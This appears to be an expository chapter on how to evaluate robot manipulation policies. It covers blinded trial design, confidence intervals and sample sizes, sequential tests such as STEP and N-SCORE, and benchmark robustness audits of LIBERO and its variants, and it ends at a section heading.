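Lighting may matter less than other things, although researchers often suspect it when results change overnight. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies under normal light and at less than a tenth of that brightness. With ten trials per policy at each level, no policy changed by more than one success. This is weak evidence about any single policy, whose true success rate could have changed by around 40 percentage points either way, but a large average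 drop across all four is unlikely. In *RoboLab*'s (2026) simulated tests, policies still succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials under very different lighting, but they were much more sensitive to the position of the wrist camera. A knocked camera is therefore a plausible and easily overlooked cause of a sudden fall in success rate.

Yakefu and colleagues concluded that changes in background hardly affect the results, after altering a typical camera image by hand and finding that policies produced much the same movements. But similar movements in response to one altered image don't guarantee similar success over a whole trial, in which small errors accumulate. The fall to 0 of 8 is a reason not to rely on their conclusion.

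They also distinguish stability from fairness. A test is stable if the same policy gets the same score each time, and fair if it ranks policies correctly. A laboratory can't achieve perfect stability, because nobody can keep a room exactly the same for a month. Fairness is easier, because the laboratory can make sure that any change in the room affects every policy equally.

### Blind trials in bundles

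A team at the Toyota Research Institute built a large experiment on this principle. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) asks whether training on many tasks helps a robot with any one of them. ("Large behavior model" is another name for a robot foundation model.) The team trained such models on about 1,700 hours of recordings, trained them further on individual tasks, and compared them with policies that had only ever learned a single task. The physical trials followed these steps:

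1. The team prepares 50 initial conditions for a task and stores an image of each.
2. It creates a bundle of trials for each initial condition, with one trial for every policy in the comparison.
3. It puts the policies in each bundle in random order.
4. The operator arranges the objects to match the stored image, using an overlay on the camera picture.
5. The operator runs the next policy without knowing which one it is, and answers yes-or-no questions such as whether the robot grasped the apple.
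6. The operator restores the same arrangement and repeats the process until every policy has had its turn, then moves on to the next bundle.

Each step removes an opportunity for bias. An operator who doesn't know which policy is next can't give a favourite an easier arrangement or the benefit of the doubt. Matching the arrangements keeps any policy from getting an easier set by luck. Because the policies take turns within minutes of each other, a loose gripper or a change in the light affects them all about equally. Randomising the order stops any one policy from always going first, which would help even if the operator had no preferences.

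The team ran 50 trials for each combination of physical task, policy and test condition. By comparison, *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on VLAs and found that 10 to 20 was typical. The Toyota experiment included 1,800 physical trials on eight tasks, from placing a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table to coring and slicing an apple, and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Other staff rechecked about 27% of a larger pool of physical trials. They disagreed with the operator about success in 2.3% of cases and about the answers to individual questions in 6.3%, so even a careful scorer with written questions makes some mistakes.

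Over all tasks combined, the large models with further training beat the single-task policies, both in normal conditions and when the team changed the objects, the robot station or the appearance of the simulated scene. The advantage was clearer after these changes. On 16 simulated tasks that the large models had already practised, they were better by a statistically significant margin on 3 in normal conditions and on 10 after the changes. They also needed less data. On one physical task, setting a breakfast table, a large model given 15% of the training demonstrations made more progress than a single-task policy given all of them.

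On the physical tasks, large models without the further training were never statistically better than the single-task policies, and were sometimes worse. The team would also have missed many of its positive findings if it had run only the usual number of trials, and it warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

### Blinding spreads in 2026

Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *The Gaussian Is Enough*, used the same kind of bundles to test an idea of their own. Many policies produce a movement by starting from random noise and refining it. Starting from something closer to a sensible movement had helped policies that learned from scratch, so the team expected it to help when adapting large models too. In 1,250 blinded physical trials on five tasks, three of the four alternatives were statistically indistinguishable from ordinary noise, and the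 fourth was worse. The result is reassuring about the method, because operators who could recognise the new idea would have had reason to favour it.

Other laboratories blind their trials in different ways. *DexSkin* (2025) used a program to shuffle the trials and hide their order from the evaluator. *Being-H0.7* (2026) ran every policy through the same server, which hid the active policy from the operator, with 20 trials per task for each method. *F4R* gave recorded videos to a scorer who did not know which method each video showed. This protects the scoring even if the person running the robot knows which method is in use.

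In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) split their policies into groups, usually of four to eight, and shuffle all the trials within each group. Operators take a break between groups because tired people score less consistently. The team calls the procedure double-blind and says it separates running a trial from judging it. But in their written protocol, the same blinded operator runs the trial and records whether it succeeded.

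Blinding can also fail. If "policy C" always hesitates before grasping, an operator will soon recognise it and may start to expect failure. *Mulligan* therefore reshuffles the anonymous labels for every initial condition and opens the sealed list of names only after the session. An operator might still recognise the hesitation, but can't learn what to expect from a label. Yakefu and colleagues propose a comparison in which the tester arranges the scene before a computer picks the policy, so even a tester who can recognise every policy on sight could not arrange the objects in its favour.

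Some blinded studies are only partly protected against changes over time. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, the operator saw only anonymous labels, and every policy ran three times from each of 28 matched layouts. But for most layouts, two of the five policies ran in later sessions, after the team used photographs to restore the scene. Photographs can show that a pot is back in place but are less useful for detecting a worn gripper.

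### What blinding cannot fix

A blinded comparison begins after the laboratory has trained and chosen the policies, so if the researchers spent a month tuning their own method and an afternoon on its rival, the results will reflect that difference. The Toyota team discovered only after its physical trials that it had scaled some of its training data incorrectly. Repeating the trials would have cost too much, so it checked the effect of the error in a smaller simulated experiment and found it slight in normal conditions. The team's confidence intervals also apply only to the checkpoints it tested, and training the same model again could produce a better or worse one.

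A laboratory can rank policies fairly and still inflate their success rates. If every policy in a bundle starts with the box in an easy position, or is judged by the same lenient definition of success, all their scores go up together.

The choice of task has the same effect on a larger scale, and blinding evaluators to the policies can't correct it. The Toyota team says it could raise or lower its success rates by making a task easier or harder. It aimed for about 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. When choosing which changes in conditions to test, it avoided those that would have made most trials fail, because trials that every policy fails can't separate good policies from bad ones. These decisions make sense for comparing training methods, but the conditions in which every policy fails are among the most important for a household to know about. If a company tests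 two table-clearing policies only on dry, well-spaced plates, even a perfect blinded comparison won't show customers how either policy handles a stack of greasy ones.

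## How many trials does a success rate need?

A published success rate can be misleadingly high by chance, even when a laboratory blinds its operators, matches its initial conditions and fixes its scoring rules. More trials reduce the influence of chance, but reducing it enough often takes hundreds, and most laboratories run far fewer.

### What a perfect score allows

The usual model treats each trial as the toss of a weighted coin. If the robot's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of exactly k successes in n trials is

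C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) counts the orders in which k successes can fall among n trials. This is the binomial distribution. The measured rate, k/n, typically misses the true rate by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which statisticians call the standard error. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error for 20 trials is 11 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many trials.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. If many laboratories calculated such intervals from their own trials, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A common shortcut is to add and subtract two standard errors from the measured rate, but this fails near 0% and 100%. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the shortcut gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the robot can never fail.

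The exact interval, devised by the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, works directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the true rate at which a result this good would happen only 2.5% of the time. For 20 successes in 20 trials,

p²⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.832

A perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. Gao and colleagues give the same figure. A table-clearing robot with that success rate would fail after about one dinner in six.

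The next table shows how slowly the interval narrows for a robot that succeeds in 70% of its trials. It uses the Wilson interval, a good approximation to the exact one.

| Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 350 of 500 | 66% to 74% |

For the imaginary robot that cleared the table in 43 of 50 trials, the interval runs from 74% to 93%. If the robot had one table to clear each day, it would fail nearly twice a week at the low end of that range and about twice a month at the high end.

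Researchers can run more trials in simulation. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) ran 500 trials on each of four groups of LIBERO tasks. On one group the policy succeeded 97.8% of the time, with an interval from 96.1% to 98.8%. That is precise enough for most purposes, but not for ranking policies that all score between 97% and 99%.

### Telling 60% from 70%

Most robotics papers compare a new policy with an old one, and chance affects both scores. To plan such a comparison, researchers choose a significance level, which is the chance of declaring a difference when the policies are equally good, and a power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. The number of trials for each policy is then roughly

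n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For true rates of 60% and 70%, this gives 353 trials per policy. Gao and colleagues get 356 from a slightly more exact formula. At that number, testing both policies would take 712 trials, or about 48 hours at the 14.8 manual trials an hour that Sandhu and colleagues managed. The number of trials depends mainly on the gap between the two rates. Separating 60% from 90% takes about 32 trials per policy, and separating 60% from 65% about 1,470.

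If two policies have true success rates of 60% and 70%, a laboratory that runs 20 trials of each has only about a one in ten chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The worse policy would score higher about a fifth of the time, and the two would tie in another tenth.

In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested two VLAs, Octo and OpenVLA, on physical robots. Each policy tried 100 times to put a carrot on a plate in a toy kitchen. OpenVLA succeeded in 76 trials and Octo in 68. The difference was not statistically significant, and the team calculated that confirming a gap of that size would take about 500 trials per policy. They warn against concluding that the policies are equally good, since OpenVLA may well be better.

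Pairing the trials can reduce the number needed. If both policies start from the same initial conditions, they tend to succeed together on easy arrangements and fail together on hard ones. McNemar's test ignores pairs with matching outcomes and checks whether one policy succeeds more often in the rest. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used it on about 10,000 pairs of simulated trials from LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO. The new method and the existing policy, π0.5, both succeeded in 7,986 pairs and both failed in 899. The new method alone succeeded in 661, and π0.5 alone in 484. Equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about twice in ten million experiments, so the new checkpoint is almost certainly better on these tasks, even though it leads by only 1.8 percentage points.

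Even with pairing, results still depend partly on chance in training. On one group of tasks, the new method beat a matched baseline in all three training runs, but the difference was significant in only one. Running more trials of a single checkpoint would not measure how much results vary between training runs.

### When 500 trials count as ten

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent, but trials in the same laboratory share a table, a camera, an operator and often the same few objects. In *PhAIL*, a benchmark in which a robot arm moves items between two bins, the policy GR00T N1.6 completed 57.8% of its work when the external camera was on the same side as the destination bin. It completed 35.6% when the camera was on the opposite side, where the other bin partly blocked the camera's view. A laboratory that never moved its camera could run 1,000 trials and get a precise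 success rate, but only for that camera position.

Claims about objects the robot has never seen have the same problem. Suppose a laboratory tests its robot on five new mugs, 20 times each. The robot always succeeds with four of them and never with the fifth, whose handle is too small for the gripper. The score is 80 out of 100, and the usual formula gives an interval from 71% to 87%. But the laboratory has learned only that the robot can handle four mugs out of five, and the exact interval for that result runs from 28% to 99%.

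Real results are rarely so extreme, but the number of objects still limits what a test can show. If there are J objects with m trials each, the standard error for new objects of the same kind is

√(σ²/J + w/(Jm))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the success rate across objects, and w is the average variance of outcomes for a single object. Increasing m shrinks only the second term. The table assumes an average success rate of 80% and a σ of 20 percentage points.

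| Test | Total trials | Standard error for new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 objects, 20 trials each | 100 | 9.6 points |
| 5 objects, 200 trials each | 1,000 | 9.0 points |
| 100 objects, 1 trial each | 100 | 4.0 points |

A hundred trials on a hundred different mugs are better evidence than a thousand trials on the same five, unless the claim is only about those five.

Researchers can allow for this in their intervals by treating the group, rather than the trial, as the unit. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which tests how policies cope with changes to the robot's hardware set-up, has 500 trials per condition but only ten tasks. It calculates its intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which draws ten tasks at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The success rate is then recalculated from all 50 trials of each task drawn. This is repeated 5,000 times, and the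 middle 95% of the resulting success rates form the interval. *LIBERO-RIG* warns that even this interval may be unreliable with so few tasks.

Trials are also grouped by operator and day. If one person ran all 50 trials on a Tuesday, the interval does not account for how results might differ with another operator or on another day.

### Peeking and many comparisons

Researchers naturally check the results as physical trials come in. Suppose two policies are equally good, and a researcher runs an ordinary significance test after every 50 trials per policy, stopping as soon as it shows a difference. With ten tests by 500 trials, the probability of at least one false win is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single test. The chance of a false win also rises when a team finds no significant difference after 50 trials, adds another 50 and tests again. Snyder and colleagues simulated this practice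 with Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, and the rate of false wins exceeded the 5% limit.

Testing many tasks also produces false wins. If a new policy is exactly as good as the old one on 20 tasks, and the laboratory tests each task separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A paper that reported only the task with that difference would look convincing. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tasks, the threshold for each test is 0.25%, and each comparison needs nearly twice as many trials to keep the same power.

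### Stopping early with STEP

Looking at the score is harmless if the stopping rule allows for it. Sequential tests do this, and statisticians have used them for decades. STEP, the version that Snyder and colleagues developed, suits the small numbers of trials common in robotics. The researchers choose the largest chance of a false win they will accept, say 5%, and the most trials they are willing to run for each policy, say 50. A computer then works out, before the first trial, which scores would justify stopping:

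1. It spreads the 5% evenly over the 50 points at which testing could stop, which gives each one 0.1%.
2. For each point, it calculates how likely every possible score would be if the two policies were equally good, whatever success rate they shared.
3. It marks as many scores as it can as reasons to stop, while keeping the total chance of a false win within the allowance built up so far.

If the new policy succeeds every time and the old one fails every time, the researchers could stop after four trials each. After three trials each, two equally good policies would have up to a 1 in 64 (1.6%) chance of producing such a score, far above the allowance of 0.3%. After four, the chance is at most 1 in 256 (0.39%), just within the allowance of 0.4%. (The real method also stops at random in some borderline cases, to use its full allowance.) A smaller lead needs more trials, and if no score justifies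 stopping by trial 50, the result is "undecided".

Snyder and colleagues replayed completed experiments to see when STEP would have stopped. They set the chance of a false win at 5% for the physical tasks and 1% for the simulated ones.

| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum trials per policy | Trials per policy when STEP stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late checkpoints | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
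| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |
| Spoon on towel, two versions of Octo (simulated) | 8.4% and 38.6% | 500 | 36 |
| Aubergine in basket, same policies (simulated) | 40% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, same policies (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

Over the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy in total, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier sequential methods. The team reports that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than such methods. It needed 74% fewer than a fixed plan of 500 trials per task, although that figure depends on how many trials the fixed plan included.

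STEP still needs independent trials. The 50 towel-folding trials for each checkpoint repeated five initial conditions ten times each, so the result applies only to those five arrangements. Stopping early also gives poor estimates of success rates. Eight trials can show that a policy does better with familiar objects, but each rate remains very uncertain, and the measured gap tends to be too large because a lucky lead ends the test sooner. Sequential tests are most useful to a developer choosing between policies, while a buyer who wants to know how often the robot will fail still needs the larger sample.

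### Getting more from each trial

A success rate counts a robot that clears 19 of 20 items as a failure, the same as one that never moves. Progress scores distinguish the two, but STEP accepts only successes and failures. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, a sequential test that works with any score between 0 and 1.

The test works like a series of bets that the new policy is better, starting with a stake of 1. After each pair of trials, the test multiplies the stake by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the progress scores of the new and old policies, and ξ, the size of the bet, is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence of an improvement at the 5% level, however many pairs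 it takes. If the new policy scored 0.8 and the old one 0.3 in every pair, and the bet stayed at 0.5, the stake would grow by 25% each time and pass 20 after 14 pairs.

The team tried N-SCORE on data from more than 4,500 physical trials and 2,000 simulated ones. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed sample size, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that use only success or failure.

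Part of the gain from scoring progress comes from asking an easier question than whether the policy finishes the task. One policy can make more progress on average than another and still finish less often. A progress score would give a lot of credit to Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policy that flipped every pancake but rarely served one. That helps a developer who wants to know whether the policy is improving, but the policy still rarely completes the task. Researchers can also change which policy scores higher by giving some stages more points than others, so they need to settle the scoring before the trials.

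Ranking ten policies involves 45 pairwise comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would divide a 5% error allowance equally among them, leaving about 0.1% for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses N-SCORE for each pair but lets the pairs share their allowance. In the simplest version with three policies, each of the three pairs starts with a third of the 5%. Once the trials settle one pair, the other two get 2.5% each, and once they settle a second, the last pair gets the full 5%. If A beats B and B beats C, the method also ranks A above C without further trials.

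*AnyRank* selects which policy to run next as results come in. It settles the easy pairs first, which leaves more trials and more of the allowed error probability for the close ones. Researchers can stop at any time with a partial ranking, and the chance that it contains any wrong ordering stays below the limit they set. They can also supply a rough ranking from simulation or their own experience. A bad guess wastes trials but doesn't make false wins more likely, provided that the researchers settle on it before the physical trials begin.

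In tests on existing robot data, *AnyRank* needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than other methods with a similar guarantee. Badithela and colleagues also compared it with Bradley–Terry models, which turn people's preferences between pairs of policies into a ranking. Those models usually gave every policy a definite place, but with small samples they often got the order wrong, so a partial ranking that leaves two policies tied is more accurate, though less satisfying.

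### PhAIL: one experiment, several winners

The company Positronic Robotics built *PhAIL*, which tests policies on a physical robot, to address these problems. The company runs the leaderboard and its software operates the test station, but the four policies it tested came from other developers. It has released the data and video of every trial, so outsiders can check the scoring.

The 13 papers in its survey typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and reported no confidence intervals or paired tests. Some ran many trials in total, including about 6,000 for RT-2, but spread them over many tasks. The physical tests of GR00T N1 typically used five objects per task, with three trials per object. The survey found one recent exception, the blinded Toyota experiment.

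*PhAIL*'s own task is to move four kinds of item (wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries) from one bin to another with a single robot arm. The company further trained each of four policies, OpenPI π0.5, GR00T N1.6, ACT and SmolVLA, on the same 449 demonstrations, which totaled about 13 hours, using the developers' default settings. The analysis covers about 995 trials, including 396 by people teleoperating the same arm. Each policy had roughly 35 trials per kind of item, in random order and with a blinded operator.

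*PhAIL* records how long the robot takes to place each item, not only whether it succeeds before a deadline. The resulting time-to-success curve, F(t), gives the share of items placed within t seconds. If the robot loses an item outside the workspace, the analysis treats that item's time as infinite, so the curve levels off below 100%. If time runs out while the robot is still working, the analysis records only that the item would have taken longer. The curve therefore shows both how fast the robot is and how often it fails.

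The human operators averaged 10.5 seconds per item, while the two best policies averaged about 77 seconds, roughly seven times as long. The people used the same arm and gripper, so the gap can't be due to the hardware. The averages count a lost item as 240 seconds, so the gap reflects failures as well as slow movements.

SmolVLA was clearly the worst policy. Which of the other three was best depended on how *PhAIL* summarised the data:

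| Summary | OpenPI π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | ACT | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items placed within 30 seconds | 47% | 51% | 44% | GR00T N1.6 |
| Average seconds per item | 77.7 | 77.2 | 100.9 | GR00T N1.6, barely |
| Speed relative to human operators, averaged over the four kinds of item | 13.8% | 13.3% | 10.5% | OpenPI π0.5, barely |
| Chance of placing an item faster than a human operator | 10.0% | 9.5% | 13.4% | ACT |

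None of the tests in *PhAIL* could separate OpenPI from GR00T, whose confidence intervals overlap almost completely. ACT's win comes from placing more items very quickly than the other two. It does worse on the rest, so its curve starts above theirs and later falls below. More trials would not make the summaries agree, because they measure different things. A warehouse would probably care most about the average time per item, while a family that leaves the robot to clear the table overnight would mind slowness much less than lost or broken plates.

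*PhAIL* also proposes a new way to test whether two policies differ, based on the largest vertical gap between their curves. It reports that this test can distinguish ACT from GR00T with 25 trials per kind of item and from OpenPI with 30, and that a test on success rates would need about 30 times as many. A curve does contain more information than a single success rate, but the size of the advantage is doubtful. *PhAIL* says that detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials, while the formula it cites gives only about 310 to 780. The figures of 25 and 30 also come from resampling trials the company had already run, which treats every chance difference between the curves as real. The test also can't show which policy is better, only that they differ.

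The rankings apply to one robot arm, one task and four kinds of item that all the policies were trained on. *PhAIL* calls them illustrative because more careful training could change the order.

### How many published records are real?

Most claimed improvements on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, could be noise, even though trials are easier to run in simulation, which should reduce the effect of chance. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) collected claims that a new policy had beaten the previous best. On LIBERO, which 79 papers used in March 2026 alone, they could show that only 19.8% of these improvements were statistically significant. The share was 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, three other simulated benchmarks.

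Most papers publish only an average score, which the audit had to work around. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 485 of 500 trials (97%) and a new one in 490 (98%), from the same initial conditions. These averages don't show whether the policies failed in the same trials, which affects how easily luck could explain the improvement. If the new policy's 10 failures are all among the old one's 15, the two disagree in only five trials, all in favour of the new policy, which would happen by luck about 3% of the time. If they fail in completely different trials, the new policy does better in 15 trials and worse in 10, and a lead at least that large would happen by luck about 21% of the time.

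Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated two thresholds for each claim. An improvement below the lower threshold can't be significant under any possible set of outcomes, and one above the upper threshold is significant under all of them. Anything in between is inconclusive. The 19.8% is the share above the upper threshold. Many of the other 80% may be real improvements, and some would probably be significant if the full results were available. According to the audit, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 do better partly because fewer papers have used them, so the scores are further apart.

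The choice of checkpoint adds another source of error to comparisons among the top LIBERO scores. A small policy trained for the audit averaged 97.6% with the best checkpoint for each group of tasks, but 95.1% with the last checkpoint. That 2.5-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between leading policies, and a significance test on the best checkpoints wouldn't reveal it.

Some recent papers report much more statistical detail. *NS-VLA* (2026) gives standard errors, uses McNemar's test on 1,200 matched pairs and calculates intervals for some of its comparisons by resampling whole tasks. Jiang and colleagues want benchmarks to state the smallest improvement that counts and to require that the outcome of every trial be reported. For LIBERO, that would be a file of 500 ones and zeros for each group of tasks, which every laboratory already has when it calculates its average.

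## Which tasks and conditions should be tested?

A thousand trials with dry, well-spaced plates would give a precise success rate, but that rate would not apply to a family that leaves greasy stacks. A useful rate has to reflect how often each condition occurs in the home where the robot will work.

### How the mix changes the rate

Suppose the robot clears 95% of easy tables and 40% of hard ones, which have stacked dishes and leftovers. Statisticians call such groups strata. If stratum j makes up a share wⱼ of the deployment distribution, and the robot succeeds there with probability pⱼ, its overall success rate is

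R = Σ wⱼpⱼ

If 80% of a household's dinners leave an easy table, R is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 84%. If only 40% do, R is 62%, even though the robot is equally capable in both homes. A laboratory that tested equal numbers of easy and hard tables and published only the average would report about 68%, which is too low for the first household and too high for the second.

The laboratory doesn't have to test in the same proportions as a household, as long as it measures each stratum separately and weights the results afterwards. The standard error of the weighted rate is

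√(Σ wⱼ²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of trials in stratum j. For the household with mostly hard tables, 100 trials give the most precise estimate if about 77 of them use hard tables, which count for more and have less predictable outcomes.

Weighting the results can't make up for conditions that were never tested. Suppose a family eats outdoors one evening in ten, the laboratory never tests outdoors, and the robot's success rate for the other dinners is 84%. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 76% to 86%, depending on how it performs outdoors.

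To find such gaps, a laboratory needs a sampling frame, which is a list of all the cases it could test or a rule for generating them. The frame for this robot might be 2,000 photographs that 100 families took of their tables after dinner. If the laboratory picks photographs at random and recreates the tables, it gets an unbiased estimate of the robot's performance on the tables in the frame, but learns nothing about families who would not agree to take photographs.

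Random draws also mean the laboratory doesn't have to test every combination of conditions. A sample of 100 dinners would measure a rate of 84% to within about seven points, however many factors vary among the dinners. The sample wouldn't show which factor causes the failures, so researchers also run controlled tests that change one factor at a time.

### LIBERO: high scores on near copies of the training data

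Policies can score well on a benchmark because it tests too narrow a range of conditions, as happens with the simulated benchmark LIBERO. It has 130 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects such as bowls, plates and bottles, with 50 training demonstrations per task. The usual test runs 50 trials on each of 40 tasks, and several policies now score about 97%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the policies trained on these same tasks, with the same instructions, objects, scenery and goals. Only the starting positions of the objects differ, by amounts too small to see.

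*LIBERO-PRO* changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the background, while keeping every task possible. The falls from above 90% to 0% in Kadam and Parsa's review come from this paper. One policy had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It grasped a can of alphabet soup when Zhou and colleagues put one where the dressing usually stood, and it grasped at air when they removed the dressing. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

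Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, asked how well a robot could do on LIBERO by looking up training demonstrations instead of learning a policy. Their controller stores about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations, along with the movements that followed each one. During a trial, it finds the 13 stored moments most similar to the current one in camera image, arm position, instruction and timing, then carries out a weighted average of the movements that followed them.

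This look-up succeeded in 91.7% of 2,000 trials, a higher rate than three of the nine public VLAs in the comparison. Its rate fell to 77.4% when it had only a tenth of the demonstrations. A VLA that scores 92% on LIBERO may have learned much more than this controller, but the score is no evidence that it has.

### Three policies with similar scores and different weaknesses

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies under seven kinds of change and built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. Three of the policies had success rates within three points of each other on the original tasks:

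| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting position | 6.6% | 37.2% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 59.1% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 80.0% |
| Noise in the images | 79.4% | 76.7% | 25.3% |
| Layout of the objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 34.3% |

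A buyer could choose either π0 or UniVLA, depending on the conditions at the site. If 80% of jobs begin with the arm in an unusual position and 20% involve noisy images, UniVLA would succeed in 45% of all jobs and π0 in 21%. If those proportions were reversed, UniVLA would succeed in 30% and π0 in 65%.

The average score over all of *LIBERO-Plus* doesn't estimate performance in deployment. Fei and colleagues balanced the kinds of change so that each would be well represented, and had no data on how often each kind happens. Some of the changes moved the camera to twice its usual distance from the scene, which few installers would do by accident, although the paper describes the changes as modest.

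Testing each change separately also overstates how well a policy will do where several things change at once. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of normal trials and in 76% after either of two changes, so each change removes a fifth of its successes. If the changes acted independently, the policy would succeed in about 61% of trials with both. When Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition, success rates were consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts. A home differs from the laboratory in many ways at once, which is another reason to test on whole dinners drawn at random.

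### Changes that call for different movements

On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero. The model also did fairly well with reworded instructions, but that may not be evidence of language understanding.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes that leave the correct movements the same, such as a paraphrase or a new colour, from those that require different movements, such as swapping two objects or naming a new target. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on *LIBERO-PRO*, after correcting how the benchmark delivered instructions to the policies. In every group of tasks, both policies did better on each change that left the movements the same than on any that required different ones.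 Swapped positions and new targets cut success by at least 42 percentage points.

Of 381 trials with π0.5 that were examined closely, 69% followed one routine from training or a mixture of several, and only 4% broke down into aimless movement. When told to put a plate on the cabinet, for example, the policy might neatly put the bowl there instead, as it had in training. Chen and colleagues argue that the instruction selects a familiar routine and the camera images guide its execution, but the policy doesn't combine the two to work out what the new situation requires. They disagree with the simpler explanation that such policies ignore language. As evidence, they replaced the policy's internal representation of one task with that of another. The arm then ended up closer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the replacement.

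The problem also occurs on physical robots. A policy on a real arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in unfamiliar positions. A policy trained on the same number of demonstrations, but chosen and paired so that the same instruction required different movements in different layouts, succeeded in 35 of 40.

A test designer can unintentionally hide a policy's weakness at new movements, because new colours and paraphrased instructions are easy to produce in bulk. If a policy succeeds in 90% of trials with such harmless changes and 40% of trials that need new movements, a test set with four harmless changes for every new movement gives an average of 80%. Clearing a table belongs mostly with the harder trials, because the plates are in different places each night.

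### Policies that have practised for the test

Some newer policies perform much better than older ones on altered tasks. On 420 tasks from *LIBERO-Plus*, Grachev and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 85.5% of trials, down from 97.7% on ordinary LIBERO. MolmoAct2 scored 82.6% and GR00T N1.7 scored 80.2%, while the older π0-FAST fell from 90.6% to 25.7%. But the look-up controller scored 82.4%, higher than seven of the nine VLAs, and with only 420 trials, π0.5's three-point lead over it could be due to chance. A policy may therefore be able to score well on *LIBERO-Plus* by doing little more than reusing its training demonstrations effectively.

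Developers can also train for a robustness test. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra recordings with altered conditions. Its success rate with new camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with new arm positions it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites a *LIBERO-Plus* score of 83.9% for another policy, VLANeXt. Its developers chose its design by trying many combinations and keeping what scored best on that benchmark. This is a sensible way to build a policy, but the score no longer measures how the policy handles changes its developers didn't plan for.

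*LIBERO-RIG* provides a check because it changes the robot's hardware in ways that *LIBERO-Plus* mostly doesn't. The specially trained version of OpenVLA-OFT did better than the standard one when the main camera was moved or turned, which were changes included in its training. The two versions scored within two points of each other when the calibration between camera and arm was poor or the control of the arm was faulty.

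*LIBERO-RIG* covers 11 kinds of hardware change at five levels of severity, with 881,500 trials across nine policies. The eight policies that ran on every group of tasks averaged 93.2% success with normal hardware, 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe. The best policy again depended on the fault. With poor calibration, X-VLA succeeded in 97% of trials and π0.5 in 75%, but after the main camera moved, X-VLA succeeded in 30% and π0.5 in 74%.

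To estimate deployment performance from these figures, a buyer would need to know how often each fault occurs and how bad it gets. A factory that recalibrates its robots every week might rarely see faults beyond the mildest level. In a home where a child knocks the camera and nobody notices for months, the middle levels seem more relevant. Maintenance records could supply this information, although *LIBERO-RIG* tests only one fault at a time.

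### Building a distribution for a household

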